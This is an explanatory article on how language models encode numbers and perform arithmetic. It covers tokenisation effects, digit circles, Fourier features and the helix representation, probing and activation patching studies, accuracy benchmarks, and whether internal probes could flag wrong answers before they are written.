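# How Language Models Represent and Calculate with Numbers, and Whether Their Arithmetic Errors Can Be Caught

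## How a language model does a sum, and how well

A language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Developers don't build a calculator into the network, so it learns whatever arithmetic it can do from its training text, which includes sums. It stores that skill in the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them) as its knowledge of grammar and geography. When somebody types in a sum, the network produces the digits of the answer by the same process it uses to produce words.

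A language model's method of adding numbers differs from the column addition children learn at school, and it sometimes gives wrong answers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, like arithmetic as a test case because each problem has one right answer and a program can generate thousands of problems. Most of their evidence comes from open models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. The models they study are small by current standards, mostly between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and the sums are short.

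### From "36+59=" to "95"

Llama 3.1 8B is an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. When it is given the prompt "36+59=", software first splits the text into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. Llama 3.1 has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so this prompt has four tokens: "36", "+", "59" and "=".

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, who took apart two-digit addition in three open models, write the rule as

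$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what that layer's attention heads add, and $m_i^{l}$ is what its MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds. The running total $h$ is the residual stream.

The vector at the "=" position initially contains no information about 36 or 59. Attention heads have to copy both numbers there, because they are the only components that move information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers then transform the vector at that position. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this process most closely in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers. In that model, a few heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into an encoding of the sum, which Kantamneni and Tegmark describe as a helix, and MLP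 layers 19 to 27 turn that encoding into scores for the answer.

These scores are called logits. The model produces one for each token in its vocabulary, which has 248,320 tokens in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model from Alibaba. Software then either picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding, or picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. With random picking, the same model can get the same sum right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

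All of this happens in one forward pass, which produces one token and uses the same layers whether the prompt is "2+2=" or "36+59=".

### One token or several

In Llama 3.1, "95" is a single token, so the model produces the whole answer in one forward pass. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models split numbers into digits. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), the number 100 is one token in Llama 3, three in Gemma and Qwen, and four in Mistral and Phi, which add a token for the leading space. In Gemma, "36+59=" is therefore six tokens, and the answer takes two forward passes, one for the "9" and one for the "5".

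Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modular Arithmetic* that models learn different tasks depending on how they split numbers into tokens. A model with multi-digit tokens must solve the entire sum in a single pass, while one with single-digit tokens needs to work out only the next digit and can leave the rest for later passes.

School addition starts from the right, so that each carry is ready when the next column needs it. A language model writes the answer from the left, so it cannot defer all the work to later digits. In 36+59, the first digit of the answer is 9 rather than 8 because 6+9 makes 15, so the pass that writes the tens digit must also determine whether the units column reaches 10. Sometimes the carry depends on more than the neighbouring column. For example, 2,347+7,652 is 9,999 but 2,347+7,653 is 10,000, so changing the last digit of one operand can change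 the first digit of the answer.

Such cases are rare in random sums. A column leaves the carry undecided only when its two digits add up to 9, which 10 of the 100 pairs of digits do. The next column alone therefore determines the carry 90% of the time, and the next two columns determine it 99% of the time. A network that used only those two columns to work out each carry would get most short sums right without having a general method for addition.

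Early tokenisers were inconsistent about which numbers had their own token. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example of 710, which has one, and 711, which doesn't. The tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it splits longer numbers into threes from the left. Llama 3.1 8B does the same, as *IGC* (2025) describes. People group digits from the right, so that each group stands for units, thousands or millions. Splitting from the left turns 1234 into "123" and "4" but leaves 567 whole, so the units digit comes first in its token in 1234 and third in 567.

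The way numbers are split into tokens also affects arithmetic in large commercial models. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, which left no one- or two-digit token at the end. The evidence on whether single-digit tokens are better overall is mixed. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which they consistently gave better arithmetic, but among the models that Bie and colleagues tested, those with single-digit tokens more often misaligned the numbers they were adding. Commercial models differ in many ways besides their tokenisers, so the controlled experiments deserve more weight.

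### In one pass, in writing, or with a tool

An accuracy figure means little unless we know how the model was allowed to work. It can answer immediately, using only the question and the digits it has already produced, or it can write out steps first. It can also call a tool by writing a request. A program outside the network then does the calculation, and the result goes back into the text.

Written steps are called chain of thought, and models sold as "reasoning" or "thinking" models produce a great deal of it before they answer. Each token a model writes becomes input to later forward passes, so the written steps serve as working memory. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports tests of Qwen and Gemma models on a chain of look-ups and additions. None of them could complete even two steps in a single turn without chain of thought, and all of them could with it. Single additions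 were nearly trivial for these models; the errors came from having to keep a running total. A UChicago News report, *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, describes the same bottleneck in networks of 2 to 12 layers trained in the standard way to multiply two four-digit numbers. Their accuracy stayed below 1% because later digits depend on earlier results that the networks had not learned to store and retrieve. These were small experimental networks, so the figure doesn't indicate how well leading models multiply.

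Writing out the steps divides a calculation into smaller pieces, but a forward pass still has to get each piece right. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B multiplies 62 by 79 by the school method. The partial products, 558 and 4340, are both correct, but the model gets 4858 when it adds them. The correct total is 4898, and no column of the addition needs a carry.

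*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested 15 models on written arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error. The share of first errors caused by losing track (using a wrong or swapped operand, or skipping a step) rose from 22.5% to 36.3% as the procedures got longer. The researchers could check the individual steps of ten models, and each of seven models reached the right final answer despite a wrong intermediate step in 12–20% of examples.

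A tool makes the arithmetic exact, but the model still has to call the tool and copy the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did far better than the other models in the tests by Bie and colleagues, and its remaining mistakes came when it skipped the tool or miscopied the output.

### Accuracy without tools in 2026

The most recent figures for leading models come from *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), which is mainly about a small network with certified exact arithmetic. For comparison, it also tested ten language models on 220 problems, 20 at each length, with a limit of 32,768 output tokens, which leaves ample room for written working. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025, updated June 2026) is an informal check that asks for seven products five times each, from 12 × 12 up to a product of two nine-digit numbers. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small open models with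 a limit of ten new tokens, which rules out written steps.

| Model | Task | Written working | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Sums of 10–1,000 digits, products of 2–20-digit numbers | Allowed | 217 of 220 | Mohsenvand |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | Allowed | 216 of 220 | Mohsenvand |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Same | Allowed | 207 of 220 | Mohsenvand |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Same | None | 23 of 220 | Mohsenvand |
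| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 | Products, up to 9 × 9 digits | Allowed | 35 of 35 each | sanand0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | None | 98.0% | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| GPT-J (6B) | Same | None | 80.5% | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Products, 3 × 3 digits | None | 26.5% | Bolton and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Products, 3 × 3 digits | None | 2.6% | Bolton and colleagues |

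The three leading models in Mohsenvand's comparison got every product right and made errors only on sums of 300- or 1,000-digit numbers. Of the 40 sums at those lengths, GPT-6.1 Sol missed 3, Claude Opus 5.5 missed 4 and Gemini 4 Argon missed 13. With numbers of the size found in invoices and lab notebooks, a leading model with room to write out its work rarely gets a bare sum wrong. These tests are too small to establish how rarely, because a model that erred on 14% of problems at a given length would still score 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty.

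Small models do worse, and their scores on one task do not carry over to another. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 60.8% of the problems in the test by Bolton and colleagues, where no operand had more than four digits, but only about 10% in Mohsenvand's test. Writing out its working in Mohsenvand's test reduced its correct answers from 23 to 3. Larger open-weight models in the same comparison scored between 121 and 199, and five of the six failed mostly by running out of tokens, which a user can at least see.

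It is harder to measure how much the leading models depend on written working. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, ran Gemini 3 at its lowest and highest thinking settings on elementary tasks, including arithmetic, comparison and digit extraction, with integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. The highest setting raised the share of exact answers from 63.4% to 85.0% on numbers longer than the benchmark's standard range, but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.4% within that range. It used 6,247 tokens per request, compared with 293 at the lowest setting. Even at the lowest setting, the model wrote an average of 169 tokens of output, many more than a number needs, so this was not a good test of how well it calculates without written working.

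Bie and colleagues told models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add two numbers and write only the answer. The numbers had 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length. Without code execution, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. Newer models have since replaced these. Also, telling a model to give only the answer does not necessarily switch off hidden reasoning.

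Repeated attempts can also help. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models 32 tries at each problem, thinking step by step, with operands of up to ten digits. Every decimal sum had at least one correct answer among the 32. In base 7, where the procedure is the same but models have had less practice, the smallest model solved 8% of three-digit sums on the first attempt and 98% within 32. The 98% is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 32 answers is correct.

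### Looking for the error inside the network

The text of an answer gives little help in spotting an error. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums were complete, well within the token budget and in the same form as its correct ones. Researchers have therefore turned to the activity inside the network, to see whether it differs early enough for a monitor to catch a wrong digit before the model writes it. A second question is whether such a monitor would be any better than recomputing the sum with an ordinary program, which takes very little computation once the numbers and the operation are known.

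Research on how a language model does a sum relies heavily on probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations, the numbers it computes during a forward pass. To test whether a model has computed the tens digit of a sum by layer 15, they record the residual stream at "=" for several thousand sums, train the probe to predict the tens digit from those vectors, and test it on new sums. The probe has to be simple, usually no more than a weighted sum of its inputs. Once the attention heads have brought 36 and 59 to the same position, a powerful enough probe could add them itself, so its success would not show whether the model had.

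Kantamneni and Tegmark use activation patching to test which parts of GPT-J affect its answer. They run the model on a "clean" prompt, say 36+59, and store its activity at some point in the network. They then run it on a "corrupted" prompt such as 12+59, replace the activity at that point with the stored activity, and measure how much the score of the clean answer, 95, rises. If it rises a lot, the answer depends on information about the first number carried by that part of the network. They averaged the effect over 100 pairs of prompts. To reduce noise, they used only sums that the model gets right, so the results don't show what happens when it gets a sum wrong.

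Researchers can identify a circuit, the small set of components that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on a task, by patching many components in turn. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that patching 17 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads recovered 80% of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 20 recovered 83.9%. A circuit found this way is an approximation, and the remaining heads may matter for particular sums.

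These methods support claims of different strength. Information is present in a model's activations if some calculation, however complex, could recover it. It is readable if a simple probe can recover it, and used if changing it changes what the model writes. For instance, a simple probe might recover whether the answer is even, although no later layer uses that information.

Mohsenvand tested both where the answer can be read inside a model and where changing the model's internal state changes its output, using a version of Qwen3.5-0.8B fine-tuned to carry out single column steps. The first test applied the network's final read-out to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. In the median addition step, the correct output ranked first from layer 19 of 24 onwards. The second test shifted the residual stream from the average for one output towards the average for another. Doing this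 after layer 20 switched the model's output in 79 of 80 addition steps, while doing it at any depth up to layer 15 switched none. The two tests agree about where in the network the output is determined, though this model had been fine-tuned on exactly these steps.

To catch errors, a monitor needs only a readable sign inside the network that the answer will be wrong, even if the network doesn't use that sign. Repairing the answer from inside the network would require more, because an edit works only if it changes information that later layers use.

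## How numbers are encoded inside a model

A monitor that reads numbers from a model's activations depends on how the model stores them. When Llama 3.1 8B receives the token "36", it first looks up a vector for that token, called an embedding. The model learns its embeddings during training, and those for numbers are highly regular, although nothing requires them to reflect numerical value. Researchers have described this regularity in four ways: as a line for size, a circle for each decimal digit, a set of waves, and a helix that combines a line with circles. The descriptions overlap, and a model may use more than one of these structures.

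### Lines, circles and waves

The simplest proposal is that the vector contains a direction along which larger numbers lie further out. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) tested this in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, using additions of numbers with 2 to 10 digits on LLaMA-2 7B and 13B and Mistral-7B. They trained a probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. At every layer, the probe's readings correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half fell within 1% of the true number. Adding a layer to the probe did not improve the results.

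Moving a model's activity along this line can change its answer. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B's residual stream towards "larger" while it was doing four-digit additions. This worked best at layers 14 to 19, where the model wrote a larger answer 73% of the time. Any larger answer counted, however, and another of their experiments suggests that the model adds using individual digits. Mistral-7B reads 5678 one digit at a time. When they replaced the activity at the "6" with activity from 9999, the model answered 5678+1234 as if the first number were 5978. The replacement changed only that digit, even though a probe at such positions can read the value of the number so far.

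Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit of the answer, often not the last. If a model calculated on a number line alone, noise would instead make its answers slightly too large or too small, so an answer of 833 might come out as 831 or 834.

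They proposed that the model stores each decimal digit $d$ on its own circle, at the point

$$\left[\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right]$$

which puts neighbouring digits 36 degrees apart, with 9 next to 0. The number 36 then has its tens digit at 108 degrees and its units digit at 216. Levy and Geva trained probes to find these circles for numbers up to 2,000. On numbers left out of the training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases they rarely got more than 20% right, and a single circle for the whole number worked less than 1% of the time. The two models split numbers into tokens differently, so the tokeniser alone can't explain the result.

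Levy and Geva then moved one digit of a number to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and asked Llama 3 8B to add 0. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. An equivalent change along a line produced the exact number less than 1% of the time. So the model uses the circles, but the low rate of exact hits suggests it may also use other encodings.

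*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the pattern as a sum of waves. In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each coordinate of the embedding vector rises and falls as the number increases from 0 to 520. A Fourier transform splits such a curve into waves of different periods and measures the strength of each. In these embeddings, the waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 were especially strong.

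On this account, slow waves give the approximate size of a number and fast waves determine its last digit. Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering waves out of a GPT-2-XL model they had fine-tuned to add numbers up to 260. Removing the slow waves from the output of every attention and MLP layer cut the model's accuracy from 99.7% to 5.9%, and removing the fast ones cut it to 27.1%. The errors also fit this account. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

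Digit circles and waves are hard to tell apart. The units circle is a wave of period 10. The tens circle stays at one point from, for example, 30 to 39 and then jumps to the next, while a wave of period 100 moves a little with every number. But if we rotate that wave's circle back by 16.2 degrees, every number lands within 16.2 degrees of the point for its tens digit, closer than to any other digit's point. A probe could therefore read the tens digit perfectly from the wave, and Levy and Geva's probe results fit either a digit circle or a wave.

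### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark, who traced two-digit addition through GPT-J, put the line and the circles into one formula. They model the vector for a number $a$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_a^l = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

with periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. $B(a)$ is a list of nine values: the number itself, and a horizontal and a vertical position on each of four circles. The matrix $C$, which they fit to the data, places those nine values in the model's much larger vector. With one circle the formula describes an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. With four, it describes several coils that share one axis.

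Dividing 36 by a circle's period and multiplying the fractional part of the result by 360 degrees gives the position of 36 on that circle. For period 5, 36/5 is 7.2, so 36 is at 0.2 of a turn, or 72 degrees.

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0° | 72° | 216° | 129.6° |
| 37 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133.2° |
| 46 | 0° | 72° | 216° | 165.6° |

On the 100-circle, 36 and 37 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 2 degrees is enough to confuse them. On the 10-circle, they are 36 degrees apart. 36 and 46 are at the same point on the 10-circle but 36 degrees apart on the 100-circle. By combining the two circles, a model can identify any number from 0 to 99 as long as its error on each stays below 18 degrees. 36 and 136 are at the same point on all four circles, so only the line separates them.

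Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because of this tolerance for error. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be perfect). But when they added numbers by adding positions on that line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right.

To test whether models use the helix, they repeated their activation patching in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but inserted the helix's approximation of the clean number's stored vector instead of the vector itself. If the approximation keeps the information the model needs, it should work almost as well as the real vector.

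The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), a compression method that keeps the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and assumes nothing specific to numbers. Both the helix and PCA had nine dimensions. On addition, the helix usually did better than PCA in all three models. The results below show the largest rise in the correct answer's score at any layer, for GPT-J on six tasks.

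| Task | Real vector | Helix | PCA | Circles without the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 |
| a modulo 2 (odd or even) | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real vector, mostly from the circles. It does worse than PCA on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. The equation is the most informative of the three because the model only has to repeat the number it was given. The helix recovers 68% of the effect there, so GPT-J's vector for a number must hold useful information that the formula leaves out.

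Kantamneni and Tegmark also checked that a formula with so many terms wasn't fitting noise. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers beat PCA on the other 20%, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Deleting the helix's dimensions from GPT-J damaged its addition about as much as deleting the whole vector, which is good evidence that GPT-J needs these dimensions to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that it adds by rotating the circles, a method they call the Clock algorithm.

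The evidence is weaker outside that setting. In GPT-J, the main direction of the line breaks sharply at 100, which suggests that the model stores three-digit numbers differently. The spike at period 2 appears in an analysis of the numbers 0 to 359 and disappears when 360 is added. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix fits the input numbers well but the sum less well, so that model may also use another method.

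### Patterns that a probe cannot read

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a spike in a Fourier transform doesn't necessarily mean a model has learned something about remainders, such as whether a number is even, although several researchers have taken it as a sign of this. The paper reports spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined, and in older word embeddings made by much simpler methods. The same spikes appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no model. People write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than 51 and 101, and that is enough to produce a repeating pattern.

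Fu and colleagues then trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. One was a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Another was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Both had the spikes, and the one at period 10 was stronger in the LSTM. They also trained linear probes to read each number's remainder from its embedding, and scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect. The transformer scored 96 for period 2 and 85 for period 10, or about 98% and 87% correct. The LSTM did no better than guessing for either period.

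Their theorem explains how this can happen. Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by the period form a group, so for period 10 all the numbers ending in 6 are together. If the embeddings have no pattern at that period, every group has the same average vector. Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can then beat guessing, although strictly this covers only probes that work by telling the averages apart. Surprisingly, they also prove that embeddings can contain a pattern of any strength and still leave the best linear probe barely above chance.

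The proof builds such embeddings with one coordinate. Place each number at

$$e(n) = A \times (\text{last digit of } n) + B \times (n \text{ without its last digit})$$

and set $A$ to 1. With $B$ = 0.001, the number 36 sits at 6.003. Every number below 1,000 that ends in 6 lies between 6 and 6.1, and a probe can read the last digit perfectly. With $B$ = 20, 36 sits at 66, 37 at 67 and 46 at 86. The last digits now run from 0 to 9 again and again along the line. A linear probe can divide a line into at most ten stretches, one for each digit, so it can't get more than 10.9% right. The pattern at period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because $B$ moves the average of every group by the same amount. What changes is how far the numbers within a group are spread out, and the spike carries no information about that.

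In the LSTM, the differences within each group were much larger than the differences between groups. Fu and colleagues then added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input, as a transformer's layers do. The LSTM's scores rose from chance to 85 for period 2 and 39 for period 10.

Changes to the training text had a similar effect. When the researchers replaced every number with a random one, keeping each number's overall frequency the same, the transformer still developed the spikes, but probe accuracy fell to chance. When they moved sequences of numbers into unrelated documents, the score for period 10 fell from 85 to 29. A model therefore seems to learn remainders that probes can read from the words and other numbers around each number. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a related explanation for the circle that models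 form for the months, tracing it to regularities in which words occur near each other.

A network can also learn these groups from arithmetic, depending on the tokeniser. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens, the probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 became nearly perfect, but when the sums fitted into a single token, they stayed near chance. With split numbers, each token of the answer is a sum with the carry into the next token removed, so the network has to learn to work with remainders. When the researchers wrote the numbers in base 15, the probes could read periods 3, 5 and 15 instead.

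None of this refutes the helix. Zhou and colleagues changed models' answers by removing waves, and Kantamneni and Tegmark changed them by patching waves in. An artefact of word counts would not explain these effects. Fu and colleagues found that linear probes can read the groups in established models. In eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, the scores for periods 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98. For remainders after division by 7, DeepSeek-V3 scored 84, while the other seven models were near chance. A linear probe could hardly get that score from a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so DeepSeek-V3's embeddings hold some further structure.

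### How exactly a probe can read a value

The readings along the line were imprecise partly because of the choice of probe. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that compares an embedding with a pattern of sine and cosine waves for each number from 0 to 999. When tested on numbers left out of its training, the probe identified the exact number almost every time across models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, and it consistently beat linear probes. It scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so the answers came from the embeddings and not from the probe.

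OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern and the probe did poorly, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A model may therefore be able to use numbers accurately even when a probe can't decode them.

Models sometimes get arithmetic wrong on numbers that a probe misreads. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of those four numbers to fit the pattern of the rest, and the model's error rate on problems involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. Most of the errors remained, and the test covered only four numbers.

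A monitor would have to work on ordinary text and at later layers, where a number's vector has mixed with its context. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes can read numbers under these conditions, using six models and passages about medicine, cooking, dates and arithmetic. In most cases, the wave-based probes read the exact number more than 90% of the time. Most of the poor results were at the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on bare sums, but probes trained on bare sums did badly on ordinary text. Much of the research on arithmetic uses bare sums, so a probe from such a study may need retraining to work in a real document.

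### Long numbers, decimals, negatives and units

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whole numbers below 1,000. For longer numbers, the model has to gather several tokens into one place. Llama 3.2 1B splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, one per token. Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on the last token, and it could read the group just before it 99% of the time. Accuracy dropped quickly once a number had more than three groups, and was close to zero for the group five places back. The model hasn't necessarily lost those earlier groups, because attention heads can still fetch them from their own positions. But a monitor that read only the last token would miss the start of a number in the billions.

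*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) probed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for the size of numbers in scientific and ordinary notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In Mistral-7B, a single linear probe recovered the size of numbers in both notations with a median error of 2.3% in artificial prompts and 19% in scientific papers. The 2.3% error depends on the artificial format, and probes trained on one notation did much worse on the other. When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, the probe's estimates were too noisy to show which was larger.

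A probe trained directly on the comparison did better, with at least 93% accuracy in every model. When Yuchi and colleagues asked the models which number was larger, the models were right only 50–70% of the time, and two of them almost always chose the second number. Fine-tuning on the task raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%, so the models already contained the information but had not learned to use it in their answers.

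*Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) found that models without instruction training often give the right digits for a negative answer but leave out the minus sign. Qwen3-8B got 4% of subtractions with negative answers right, while its instruction-trained version got all of them right. Yet a linear probe on the final layer predicted the sign of the result at least 99% of the time in Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

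That probe result is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a simple probe can find the sign itself by subtracting one readable size from another. The same objection applies less strongly to the comparison probes of Yuchi and colleagues. In four of their seven models, the direct probe did much better on close pairs than reading the two sizes separately and comparing them, which suggests that those models had computed the comparison themselves.

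Decimals have received less attention. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) examines models continuing a series of measurements. Before the model wrote the next number, probes predicted its order of magnitude correctly more than 90% of the time. For series with values between −1 and 1, they also gave finer estimates. The probes were estimating the model's forecast, though, and a probe can estimate a decimal well without getting every digit right. Yuchi and colleagues left out negative exponents, so their results don't cover numbers such as 10⁻³. Levy and Geva left fractions to future work.

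Units add a further difficulty, because 110 cm has a larger number than 1.2 m but is a shorter length. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) compares several explanations of how models judge such pairs. A rough combination of two differences, one between the numbers and one between the units, best fit both the models' answers and their internal activity. Conversion to a common unit fit less well. The models also made more mistakes when the two quantities were close, as expected from such a shortcut. A probe that reads "110" correctly therefore does not show that the model has the length right, and a monitor for doses or measurements would have to check the unit as well.

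## How a model computes an answer

Storing 36 and 59 as points on circles makes addition simple in principle. Adding 59 to 36 means rotating the point for 36 by the angle that represents 59, just as moving a clock's hour hand five hours past ten brings it to three. The Clock algorithm, which Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute to GPT-J, uses this idea.

### The Clock algorithm in GPT-J

GPT-J starts with the helix for 36 at one token position and the helix for 59 at another. Kantamneni and Tegmark identified the 20 attention heads that matter most for addition. Eleven of them, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the "=" position. Four more, in layers 15 to 18, carry a mixture of the operands and the sum.

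MLP layers then perform most of the calculation. An MLP layer consists of thousands of units called neurons (16,384 per layer in GPT-J). Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream at its position, then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activation. In layers 14 to 18, the neurons mostly respond to the helices of the two operands, and their combined output increasingly resembles the helix for the sum. In layers 19 to 27, they mostly respond to the sum's helix and raise the logits of matching answers. Five attention heads, mostly in layers 24 to 26, also pass the sum's helix directly to the output.

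Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this account by patching. They replaced the residual stream at "=" with a nine-dimensional helix for the sum, and at some layers this raised the right answer's score more than a 27-dimensional PCA approximation did. When they kept only the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, and held the rest at their average activity, GPT-J still completed 80% of the test prompts correctly. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with the operands and the sum, most often at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real inputs with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance.

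The account has a gap in the middle. Layers 14 to 18 take in two helices and produce one, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines them. They suggest that the model uses trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two operands on one circle. The identity multiplies a value from one operand by a value from the other. GPT-J's neurons don't multiply their inputs. Each one takes a weighted sum and passes it through a fixed curve, so it would take a group of them to approximate a product, and there are many ways to do that. Some small networks that researchers trained on addition with remainders use a different method, the Pizza algorithm, although they also arrange numbers in circles. Finding circles before and after the calculation therefore doesn't prove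 that GPT-J rotates one by the other.

The broader division of labour, in which attention moves the operands and MLP layers combine them, also appears in a larger model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) applied the final read-out after every attention and MLP layer of GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters and 44 layers. The operands appeared in the read-out only after attention layers. The correct sum became the top prediction at around layers 32 to 34 for numbers below 100, and later for larger ones. GPT-2 XL, which can't do these sums, showed no such division.

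The need to move operands to the last position may also limit what a model can do in one pass. GPT-NeoX-20B solved at most 12% of problems with three operands, and in 62% of these problems the read-out showed at most one operand reaching the last position. The others may still have arrived, since the read-out often showed only one operand even in two-operand sums that the model usually solves.

### Adding the angles for 36+59

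The table follows the Clock algorithm on the four circles of the helix.

| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Without full turns | Possible answers from 0 to 198 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° | Every odd number |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° | 0° | Every multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° | 180° | 5, 15, 25, … 195 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

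On the 10-circle, the total goes past a full turn, and that extra turn is the carry from 6+9. Removing it loses no information, because the 100-circle encodes each number's units as well as its tens. The total on the 100-circle is therefore the angle for 95, without a separate carrying step.

The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit. Together they leave 20 possible answers, all ending in 5. The tens digit must come from the circle with period 100 or from another estimate of size, such as the straight line in the helix. The line also separates 95 from 195.

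This estimate can be rough because the possible answers are 10 apart. Any estimate between 90 and 100 is closest to 95. An estimate of 89 is closer to 85, and 101 is closer to 105, so an estimate outside that range produces an answer with the right last digit but the wrong tens digit.

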